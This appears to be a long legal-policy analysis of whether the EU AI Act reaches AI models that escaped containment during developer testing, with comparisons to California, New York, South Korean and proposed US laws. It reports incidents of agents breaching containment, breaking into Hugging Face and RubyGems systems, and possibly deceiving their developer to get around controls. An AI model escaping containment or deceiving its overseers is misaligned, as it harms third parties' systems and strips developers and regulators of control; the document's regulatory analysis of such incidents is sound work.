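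In Dublin on 14 October she listed the topics as "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used" but named no companies. The list matches the August requests, so the speeches alone do not show that the Office had asked about particular incidents.

The names came from Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), published the same day. According to a summary of that report, Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), the Office had found the documents that the two companies volunteered insufficient. The Commission confirmed the recipients in November. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* notes that panel members contributed questions, and that the Office asked both companies:

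- about every instance in which a model had breached containment
- whether the EU was affected
- what they had changed in their risk assessment and their safety and security practices

The Commission also wanted to know about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to a Rapporteur article summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

The Office had good legal grounds to request the information. Both companies sell models in Europe, so they are providers, and Article 91 covers questions about a provider's compliance. But a request does not establish a breach, and a company can be obliged to answer questions about an incident that turns out to lie outside the Act.

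### The case for leaving tests alone

Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". In his view, its drafters never foresaw agents escaping from tests.

The text gives him a good deal of support. Article 2(8) excludes testing before release, so the exclusion depends on the timing of a test, regardless of its outcome. Legislators wrote one exception, for testing in real-world conditions, and could have added another for accidents. The European Commission itself says publicly that research, development and prototyping before market release are not subject to the Act.

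Legal certainty also supports Scannell's position, because a developer needs to know which rules apply when it starts a test. If the Act applies only once a model escapes, the developer had no duty under the Act to prevent the escape, and it is hard to see what it could have breached at that moment.

### The case for acting after an escape

An unnamed Commission official gave Euronews the opposing view. "We won't enforce in the testing phase," the official said, but the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. The Commission compares such a case to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and Euronews reported that the incident affected customers in the EU.

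The exclusion exists because a contained experiment affects nobody outside the laboratory. That reason no longer holds once a model is inside another company's servers, and the people at risk are then the ones the Act is supposed to protect. Article 55 also requires providers to address systemic risks that stem from a model's development, which would make little sense if the Act excluded everything that happened during development.

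A narrow reading, under which the Act did not apply before release, would also leave the AI Office with no authority over some of the riskiest work on a model. Developers often test a model's most dangerous abilities at that stage, with its safeguards off.

The Commission could answer the objection about legal certainty with what it told Soares, that providers' duties cover a model's whole lifecycle. On that view, the duty to contain the model existed before the escape, and the escape only gave the Commission a reason to enforce it. This answer works for a company that is already the model's provider. The official's statement went further, because it treated the effect on the EU market as enough for the Act to apply.

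### Was it testing in real-world conditions?

The Commission's most obvious textual support is the last sentence of Article 2(8): "Testing in real world conditions shall not be covered by that exclusion." But Article 3(57) defines such testing more narrowly than the ordinary meaning of the words, which would plainly cover a model moving through a real company's servers.

| Element of Article 3(57) | An accidental escape |
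|---|---|
| Temporary testing of an AI system | Probably met, since an agent is a model combined with tools, though the definition does not mention models |
| For the system's intended purpose | Doubtful, because the developer intended an attack on a practice target |
| In real-world conditions, outside a laboratory or simulated environment | Met in fact, but not by design |
| With a view to gathering reliable data and verifying that the system conforms to the Act | Not met, unless the developer meant to collect data outside |

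The last element is the hardest for the Commission, because "with a view to" describes a purpose. OpenAI had built a sealed environment to keep its models from touching real systems. Anthropic's position is somewhat weaker because it mistakenly ran its tests with a live internet connection, so a lawyer could argue that they never took place in a closed laboratory. Even so, Anthropic was not trying to learn how its models behaved on other companies' servers.

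According to the end of the definition, real-world testing does not count as placing a system on the market or putting it into service "provided that" the developer meets the conditions of Article 57 or 60. Article 57 covers test programmes that authorities supervise. Article 60 requires, among other things, a test plan, approval from a national authority and normally the informed consent of participants. An accident meets none of these conditions, so the Commission could make the more inventive argument that uncontrolled real-world testing does count as market entry.

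This probably reads too much into the proviso, which protects tests that might otherwise look like supply, such as lending a hiring tool to an employer for three months. A test without that protection counts as market placement or putting into service only if it meets the ordinary definition of one or the other.

The Commission would also gain little by establishing only that Article 2(8), which excludes certain activities from the Act, does not apply. The developer would then fall under the general rules on scope, and it would still matter whether it is a provider. The conditions in Article 60 concern high-risk systems, and an agent that looks for security flaws is not normally one.

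### Can an accident put a model on the market?

Placing a product on the market requires supplying it. According to the Commission's *Blue Guide*, making a product available presupposes an offer or agreement to transfer ownership, possession or some other right in it. Hugging Face made no such agreement and received no model it could use. The models' weights may never have left OpenAI's computers, because an agent can act on a remote server while its model runs elsewhere.

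"Putting into service" fits no better, because the victim of a break-in is not a deployer and the provider did not intend the escape. Scannell was right to call it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape during development as putting an agent into service.

In *Veedfald* (2001), an EU product liability case, a Danish hospital had damaged a kidney by flushing it with a defective fluid before a transplant. The Court of Justice held the fluid's maker liable, but explained that the law's exemption for products not yet in circulation covers uses contrary to the producer's intention, for example before manufacture is complete. An escaped model resembles the products covered by this exemption.

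Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, raised the same issue with Soares. Under the EU's newer Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. Gori asked whether the manufacturer's word should be enough, or whether regulators should examine what the company did to prevent it. That is a sensible question for a court deciding on compensation, but under the AI Act, carelessness does not turn an accident into supply. Carelessness matters for fines, which require intent or negligence, but only once the Act applies.

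A leak of the model's weights would be a harder case because strangers could then run the model in Europe, but the thief would still be the one supplying it, not the developer.

### Models already on sale

The Commission has a better argument that does not depend on the escape, because Article 2(8) excludes testing only before a model enters the market. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale in Europe when OpenAI ran the test, the exclusion no longer applied, and OpenAI owed the duties in Article 55. The same applies to any test of Mythos 5 after 9 June, when Anthropic began selling its public version, Fable 5, in Europe.

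The date of each test therefore matters more than where the model ended up. OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June and disclosed the incident on 21 July, which left little time for a European launch in between. If the unreleased model came from the same large training run as one already on sale, the Commission's guidelines treat the two as one model.

The table gives the likely answers for a developer whose model escapes during a test. They are inferences from the Act and the guidelines.

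| The model at the time of the test | Does Article 2(8) exclude the test? | What the developer owes under Article 55 |
|---|---|---|
| On sale in the EU, or a version of a model on sale there | No | All the duties, including incident reports |
| Separate model that the developer plans to sell in the EU | Probably | At launch, an assessment that takes the escape into account |
| Separate model for American partners only | Probably | Nothing because of the escape |
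| Unreleased model that staff in the EU already use for real work | Doubtful | Probably all the duties, if Recital 97 covers such use |

The second row fits a theory that surfaced in December. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Suppose that Alder, the imaginary US developer, loses control of a model during a test in July and starts selling it in Europe in November. The Commission can ask whether the risk assessment Alder finished before the launch dealt properly with the accident. The duty to assess that risk plainly exists, so the Commission can use the accident as evidence without having to show that the Act applied in July.

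The RubyGems incident fits the same pattern. According to Soares, the Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had failed to submit the incident report the Act requires. That position assumes OpenAI already had to file incident reports for the models involved, which is much easier to defend if those models were on the European market in May.

Timing limits any fine, however, because Article 101 did not apply until 2 August 2026. The RubyGems incident, the Hugging Face breach and the three cases Anthropic disclosed in July all happened before then. EU law forbids a heavier penalty than the one in force at the time of the offence, and the Court of Justice applies this principle to competition fines. To impose a fine, the Commission would probably need a breach that continued after 2 August, such as a missing report or a risk assessment the provider had still not corrected. A false answer to the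 October questions would be a new breach.

### Effects in Europe and the scope of a statute

The official's reference to an "impact on the EU market" resembles the effects doctrine of EU competition law, under which the EU may apply its rules to conduct abroad that will foreseeably have an immediate and substantial effect in the Union.

*Gencor* (1999) concerned a plan to merge the South African platinum businesses of Gencor, a South African company, and Lonrho, a British one. The mines were in South Africa, but the Commission prohibited the merger because of its likely effect on the European market. The EU's Court of First Instance upheld the decision.

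In *Intel* (C-413/14 P, 2017) the Court of Justice accepted the same test. Part of the case concerned agreements between Intel and the Chinese computer maker Lenovo about processors for delivery in China. The Court held that probable effects were enough. It considered Intel's strategy as a whole, which aimed to keep Lenovo notebooks with a rival's processors off every market, including Europe's.

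An escaped model could meet this test. If Alder tested an attack agent in Nevada behind a faulty network barrier, and the agent disabled a hospital's records in Lyon, the effect would be immediate and substantial. It would arguably be foreseeable too, because Alder would have built the barrier to prevent something of this kind. It is less clear whether the Hugging Face breach meets the test, since little is public about how badly it affected European customers.

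But the doctrine establishes only whether international law permits the EU to regulate the conduct, not whether the statute does so. The court in *Gencor* started with the statute. The merger regulation applied to companies above certain levels of turnover, including turnover in Europe, and did not require them to produce anything there. The court then considered whether applying the regulation to a South African merger was compatible with international law.

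The text of the competition rules in *Intel* also refers to effects. The EU treaty bans agreements that have the object or effect of restricting competition within the internal market, and bans abuse of a dominant position there. Article 2(1)(a) of the AI Act, by contrast, depends on where a provider places a model on the market. The Act mentions a significant impact on the Union market in its definition of systemic risk, but that definition describes the danger a provider must manage and does not determine who is a provider.

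The Commission could reply that courts sometimes read a law's territorial scope in light of its purpose. In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), the Court of Justice held that online sellers could not avoid EU trade mark law merely because their goods were outside the Union. But those sellers were targeting European consumers, which is much closer to entering the market than losing control of a test is. A court would have to go much further to classify Alder as a provider because of the damage in Lyon.

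The doctrine would help the Commission if the EU amended the Act to cover any model whose development causes serious harm in the Union. A foreign developer might then object that the EU was regulating research in another country, and *Gencor* and *Intel* would be a strong answer. Under the present text, the Commission's wider view is probably wrong for a model that has never entered the market, but its narrower argument about models already on sale is sound.

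### The state of the case in December

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into both companies. According to Stanciuc, the investigations could open that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing both companies' replies. By 6 December the Commission had announced no formal proceedings and had not found that either company broke the Act. Opening proceedings would not mean it had found a breach.

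The Commission was also under pressure to go further. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders from several policy organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The signatories asked the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to build the capacity to check what providers report about themselves. That capacity matters here because the companies hold most of the evidence about when they tested each model and how they contained it.

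Removing a model from the market might not prevent another escape. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out to Soares that a provider can say it has shut down one model and is using a different one. He suggested that the AI Office check whether OpenAI and Anthropic are keeping their promises under the Code of Practice, and clarify whether it could require limits on internet access until a company has fixed its safety problems. If a provider offered to limit internet access in all its tests and the Commission made the offer binding, the limits could also cover models the provider never sells in Europe.

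## 2025 to December 2026: laws and proposals that do not wait for market entry

A law on AI models has to specify when a developer's duties begin and what links the developer to the lawmaker's territory. The EU AI Act uses placement on the EU market for both, so it does not cover a model that stays abroad. California, New York and South Korea start the duties earlier, and members of the US Congress have proposed going further.

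| Law or bill | Trigger | Unreleased models | Reach abroad | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Placing the model on the Union market | Mostly outside the Act, apart from early notification and probably some internal use | Foreign providers that enter the market | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover; withdrawal |
| California, SB 53 | Starting to train a model meant to exceed 10^26 operations | Covered, including risks from internal use | No territorial clause; in practice, developers with a link to California | Up to $1 million per violation |
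| New York, RAISE Act | The same amount of computing power, for a model at least partly developed, deployed or operating in New York | Covered, including risks from internal use | Developers elsewhere, if some of that activity takes place in New York | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Training compute of at least 10^26 operations, plus two conditions on technology and risk | Risk duties cover the whole lifecycle | Activity abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users | Suspension orders; fines up to 30 million won (about $20,000) |
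| FRONTIER Act (US bill) | Size of the developer and advanced nature of the model | Covers development as well as deployment | Depends on the final text | Government could block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act (US bill) | Planned release of an advanced model | Approval needed before release | Depends on the final text | Government could block dangerous models |
| SAFE AI Act (US discussion draft) | Work at AI companies, before and after release | Government evaluators inside the companies | Depends on the final text | Government could block dangerous models; liability for harm to third parties |

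### California: duties from the start of training

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, or who intends to use that many. Most of the duties apply only to large developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million.

Suppose Alder, the imaginary US developer, is based in San Francisco, earns more than $500 million and gives its new model only to twelve partners in Canada. Alder becomes a frontier developer on 1 April, when training starts, because it intends to use 3 × 10^26 operations. It must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including risk from its own use of the model. If it assesses that internal risk, it must send a summary to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three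 months.

Before the Canadian partners get access, Alder must also publish a transparency report that summarizes its risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, with no requirement about where that party is located. The only exception is access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model. A partner-only release therefore counts as deployment if the partners use the model for their own work.

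Anthropic was in this position in April, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview to the members of Project Glasswing. The exception for evaluation probably did not apply, because the members used the model to repair their own software. Anthropic published a system card, a long technical description of the model, and SB 53 accepts a system card as a transparency report. So Europeans could read a risk assessment of a model that they could not use and that EU law probably did not cover. But Anthropic published system cards before SB 53 existed, so the law may not be why it published this one.

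SB 53 is less useful after something goes wrong. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, but the theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model qualifies only if somebody is injured or killed. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was therefore probably not reportable, unless OpenAI's models had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill shows that legislators narrowed some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and made the assessments of internal use confidential.

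A $1 million penalty is 0.01% of a year's revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion. CMS calls the sum "hardly a major disincentive" and points out that SB 53 does not prohibit releasing a model with catastrophic risks. California also has no power to test a model. The law does produce information, but the AI Office gets only the published part. State officials may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but the statute does not mention foreign authorities.

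Applying obligations from the training stage also does not solve the problem of reaching developers abroad. The California Supreme Court held in *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011) that the state's statutes are presumed not to apply to conduct outside California unless the legislature clearly intended them to. A laboratory in Paris that trains a model in France for French customers would therefore have a strong defence against a claim under SB 53. The law covers most of the relevant companies because they are in California, so the EU would not get the same coverage by copying its wording.

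### New York: developed, deployed or operating in the state

Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it on 27 March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments bring the law closer to California's. The amendments take effect on 1 January 2027.

The definitions and the reports on internal use are largely the same, but New York adds an explicit territorial link. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) limits the law to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York". Alder's model for Canadian partners would be outside the law if it were developed, deployed and operated only in California and Canada. The law would cover it if some of Alder's engineers developed it in Manhattan, or if a Canadian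 bank let its New York branch use it. If the amended law had been in force in April 2026, it would clearly have covered Mythos Preview, provided that JPMorganChase's New York staff used the model.

New York is stricter than California in several respects:

- A developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident.
- A large developer must file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, and must renew it every two years. A missing statement costs $1,000 a day.
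- The large developers pay the cost of supervision between them.
- A new office in the Department of Financial Services can add reporting requirements by regulation.

The office also has discretion to send incident reports and summaries of internal-use assessments to "other governmental entities." The law does not define that phrase, so it could include the AI Office, which would give the Commission a lawful source of information about models that their developers keep in the United States. New York would have to agree to share the documents, and a developer would probably object that the legislature meant only American authorities.

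### South Korea: effects in the country

South Korea's AI Basic Act (also translated as the AI Framework Act) has applied since 22 January 2026. According to Chambers' *A New Era for AI*, Article 4 extends it to activities abroad that affect the Korean market or users in Korea. Of the laws in force, it has the widest reach as written.

The Korean law's safety duties apply to systems trained with at least 10^26 operations. According to Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, the system must also use state-of-the-art technology and pose risks that could have a broad and significant impact on life, physical safety or fundamental rights. The developer must assess and reduce risks throughout the lifecycle, set up a system for responding to accidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Park writes that no Korean model had reached the threshold by early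 2026, so in practice these duties were aimed at a few American companies.

Alder's training run would pass 10^26 operations on 4 May, but the law would also require a connection with Korea. If all twelve partners are in Canada and use the model only there, Article 4 probably doesn't apply. If a criminal steals a partner's password and uses the model to shut down a hospital in Busan, Korean authorities could argue that Alder's activity has affected Korea. Alder would reply that the criminal caused the harm, and that a hospital under attack is not a "user". Park argues that the statute mostly protects the users of AI, when rules on AI risk should protect everyone a system may affect. A case involving a Korean partner would be simpler. Samsung reportedly joined Project Glasswing in June 2026, and if its staff in Korea used Mythos Preview, Anthropic had a user there.

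A foreign company may also have to appoint a Korean representative. The International Trade Administration, a US government agency, gives the thresholds:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million)
- an average of at least a million daily users in Korea over the last three months of the year

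A company can also be required to appoint a representative after being fined for disobeying the ministry. Meeting one threshold is enough, so a large American developer could need a representative even if it has few Korean customers.

The sanctions are far too small for such companies. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) lists fines of up to 30 million won for failing to tell users about AI, failing to appoint a representative, disobeying a corrective order, or refusing an inspection. The list does not include breaching the safety duties, so the ministry could fine a company for a breach only after ordering it to comply and being ignored. The ministry has also promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines. It can suspend a dangerous service, but suspension has no effect on a model that nobody offers in Korea.

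### The bills in Congress

Republican Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with Democratic support. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that increase with the developer's size, including risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. That version would also have set national standards to avoid laws that vary from state to state.

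By December there were two rivals and a revised FRONTIER Act. Transformer (December 2026), in "The strongest AI bills yet", reports that each of the three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, while leaving stronger state laws in place. They differ in how early the government steps in:

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
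- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

For Alder's Canadian partners, the MONITOR Act's effect would depend on whether Congress counts supplying a model to a few chosen organisations as a release. California's definition of "deploy" would answer that question. Evaluators under the SAFE AI Act could see the model while only Alder was using it, so the partners' location would hardly matter under that Act.

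None of the three is law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Bills that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

Even if one of these proposals passed, Europe would depend on American decisions. The new regulator would be part of the department that barred foreign nationals from two models in June 2026, and it could block European partners' access to a model as easily as it could make the model safer for them.

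### Starting the duties earlier in Europe

The EU could amend the AI Act so that some duties begin with training or internal use, but it would still need a link between a foreign developer and the EU. The table shows how three possible links would apply to a model that Alder gives only to American partners. These results are inferences, since the Commission has proposed none of these amendments.

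| Link with the Union | Is Alder's model covered? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Someone develops or uses the model partly in the Union, as in New York's law | Yes, if Alder's Dublin engineers work on it or with it | Alder can keep the model away from Dublin |
| The developer sells any general-purpose model in the Union | Yes, if Alder sells an older model in Europe | A company without EU sales stays outside |
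| The model has serious effects in the Union, as in Korea's law | Perhaps, once it has caused harm or clearly threatens to | Nobody knows in advance which models are covered |

New York's wording would usefully replace the long argument from Recital 97 about internal tools with a plain rule. But it would do little about Mythos-style releases, because a developer could avoid the duties by limiting access to staff in America.

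The most promising link is through the company's other sales. The leading American developers all sell models in Europe, so the Commission could question them and collect fines from their revenue. The duty could also be modest, requiring a provider only to notify the AI Office of every model it trains above a set threshold, wherever it uses the model, and to send a summary of the risks from internal use. Large developers already write such a summary for California, so sending a copy to Brussels would take little extra work.

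There are good arguments against going further. A duty to evaluate every large model from the first day of training would regulate experiments that never leave the laboratory, which legislators deliberately avoided doing in 2024. Companies would also have to send details of their most sensitive work to a foreign authority, and the US government might object or require a licence. A short notification avoids most of these difficulties, but it only informs the AI Office that a model exists and doesn't let anyone test it.

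### Testing shared among national institutes

European officials could learn more about a foreign model by working with the institutes that already have access. In November 2024 ten governments and institutions, including the United States, the United Kingdom, South Korea and the European Commission, formed an international network of AI safety institutes. In one of the network's first joint exercises, members tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which they could do without the developer's permission because anyone could download the model.

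A model released only to selected partners is harder for the AI Office to test. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview before its release, while ENISA waited until September for Mythos 5. If Anthropic had agreed to let AI Office staff join the British tests, the Commission could have had first-hand results in April. The British institute could at least share its methods, so that the AI Office would not have to design its own simulated networks.

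The US order of 12 June could also have disrupted joint testing. The British institute is a foreign organisation too, so under the letter's wording it needed a licence for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Only the American member of the network could have continued without one. Joint testing is worth having as a quick and cheap source of evidence, but it works only while the developer and its government cooperate, and it gives nobody the power to order a company to fix the problems it finds.

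### An international monitoring body

An international monitoring body of the kind Finland and Norway have proposed could inspect AI laboratories regardless of where their models were on sale. The AI Office cannot inspect a laboratory in California because the EU has no authority there, but international inspectors could if the United States had agreed to admit them. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency similarly visit nuclear sites under agreements that the inspected countries have signed.

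An international body's effectiveness would depend heavily on which countries join. Without the United States and China, it could share findings about models its members can already access, but it would have no access to others. Models are also harder to track than nuclear material, because a developer can train one in any large data centre and copy it in minutes.

Uuk describes a related proposal from Canada for a Technology Stability Board. The organisations behind November's open letter asked EU leaders to support it. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, whose recommendations take effect only when its members adopt them. If Canada has something similar in mind, the board could agree on common tests and warn governments about a dangerous model, but could not demand access to it.

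Uuk summarises a Financial Times report that the EU renewed its push for a global pact after Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, saw cooperation with the new Congress as an opening for talks on global rules, but expected slow progress. Virkkunen was pursuing the matter through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. A treaty with inspections is unlikely to come in time to help with the models of 2027.

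### Enough law, too little machinery?

CEPS, a Brussels think tank, argued in June 2026 that Europe does not need a new law because the AI Act already covers most of the problem, including foreign developers and the riskiest open-source models. It said Europe lacks an AI Office that can test offensive cyber capabilities itself instead of relying on what developers report.

CEPS is right about models on the European market, where a shortage of skilled staff limits the AI Office more than the wording of its powers does. But more staff would not let the Office demand a separate model that Alder gives only to American partners. Better testing and a wider legal link solve different problems, and better testing is quicker because it needs money and recruitment instead of new legislation.

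CEPS also argues that a developer can keep a hosted model out of Europe by refusing European customers, but loses that control once it publishes the weights anywhere, because anyone can download them. Italy banned the Chinese developer DeepSeek's app within 72 hours of the app's launch in January 2025, and authorities in 13 jurisdictions opened investigations, but the weights remained available, including on Hugging Face.

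CEPS expects openly available models to match the most capable closed ones after about six months, which would weaken any remedy aimed only at partner-only releases. It describes the delay as time for defenders to prepare. Its evidence for the six-month estimate is mixed. It cites a gap of 3.3% between the best closed and open models on Arena, a leaderboard where people vote for the answer they prefer, which is a poor measure of skill at breaking into networks. It also reports that success rates on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, rose from 5% to 96% in about two years, but this shows the progress of the whole field, not how far open models were behind. Still, Anthropic forecast 6 to 12 months, so a lag of months is a reasonable assumption.

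CEPS would therefore place duties on the platforms that distribute weights, such as GitHub and Hugging Face. Its claim that Hugging Face has no regulatory mandate goes too far, because the EU's Digital Services Act already requires hosting services to act on notices of illegal content. That law defines illegal content to include information that breaks EU law in connection with the supply of a product. The definition arguably covers the weights of a model on the market in breach of the AI Act, but this is untested.

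A clear duty would be better than that argument. Platforms could delay the publication of a very large model until its developer had notified the AI Office, and could remove a model after an order under Article 93. These measures would make the model less convenient for most people to obtain and give the Commission a company it can reach when the developer does not respond, although a determined criminal could still find a copy on a mirror site or a file-sharing network. But platforms would find it as hard as regulators do to tell which uploads are dangerous, and might remove harmless research to be safe.

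### Do stricter rules send launches elsewhere?

The usual objection to a wider law is that companies will launch elsewhere first. Since 2023, Europeans have already had to wait for many AI products. The table compares each product's first release date with the date it arrived in the EU.

| Product | First release | Release in the EU | Delay | Law that the company or a regulator cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
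| Google Bard | 21 March 2023 | 13 July 2023 | Nearly 4 months | Data protection |
| Meta AI | 27 September 2023 | March 2025 | Nearly 18 months | Data protection |
| ChatGPT's advanced voice mode | 24 September 2024 | 22 October 2024 | 4 weeks | No particular law |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | 28 October 2024 | 31 March 2025 | 5 months | Digital Markets Act |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | 9 December 2024 | 28 February 2025 | Under 12 weeks | No particular law |
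| OpenAI's deep research tool | 2 February 2025 | 5 February 2025 | 3 days | No particular law |
| Live translation on Apple's AirPods | September 2025 | December 2025 | 3 months | Digital Markets Act |

Google postponed Bard after Ireland's data protection regulator said the company had not shown it an assessment of the privacy risks to users. Meta stopped its European launch in June 2024, when the same regulator asked it to delay training models on people's Facebook and Instagram posts. The version it released in 2025 offered only text chat, and Meta said it had not trained the underlying model on European users' data. Apple objected to the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires it to open parts of the iPhone's software to rivals.

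Apple's case is a fairly good test of the AI Act's role. Apple withheld the new functions from iPhones and iPads in the EU but offered them on Macs there from October 2024. The Digital Markets Act's duties covered iOS and iPadOS but not macOS. The AI Act makes no such distinction, so it can't explain the difference.

Comparisons with the United Kingdom, where the AI Act does not apply, support the same conclusion. OpenAI withheld Sora there as well as in the EU. Google launched Bard in Britain on the first day, even though British data protection law was almost identical to the EU's. A regulator's attitude and the state of its talks with a company can matter as much as the text of the law.

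The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models have so far had little visible effect on launch dates. They began to apply on 2 August 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5 in Europe and elsewhere five days later. Anthropic put Fable 5 on sale in Europe on the day of its general release in June 2026. Mythos is the main exception, but Anthropic said it chose to release the model to selected partners for security reasons, and the later difficulties came from the US government.

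The table supports only the narrow conclusion that EU rules have delayed some products by weeks or months, usually on data protection or competition law grounds. It leaves out products that never reached Europe and small companies that never tried to enter. Companies also choose which reasons to make public, and a company that blames a law for a delay may hope to get the law changed. When Meta kept some Llama models from European developers, it blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment but did not name a decisive provision.

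Under the present Act, a developer can postpone its duties by launching in America first, so the law already rewards the behaviour that critics fear from a stricter one. If the duties depended on the company's other European sales, holding back a single model would bring no legal advantage. To avoid the duties, the company would have to leave the European market altogether. For a developer with large sales there, leaving would cost far more than sending the AI Office a notification and a summary, though for one with a few European customers it might not.
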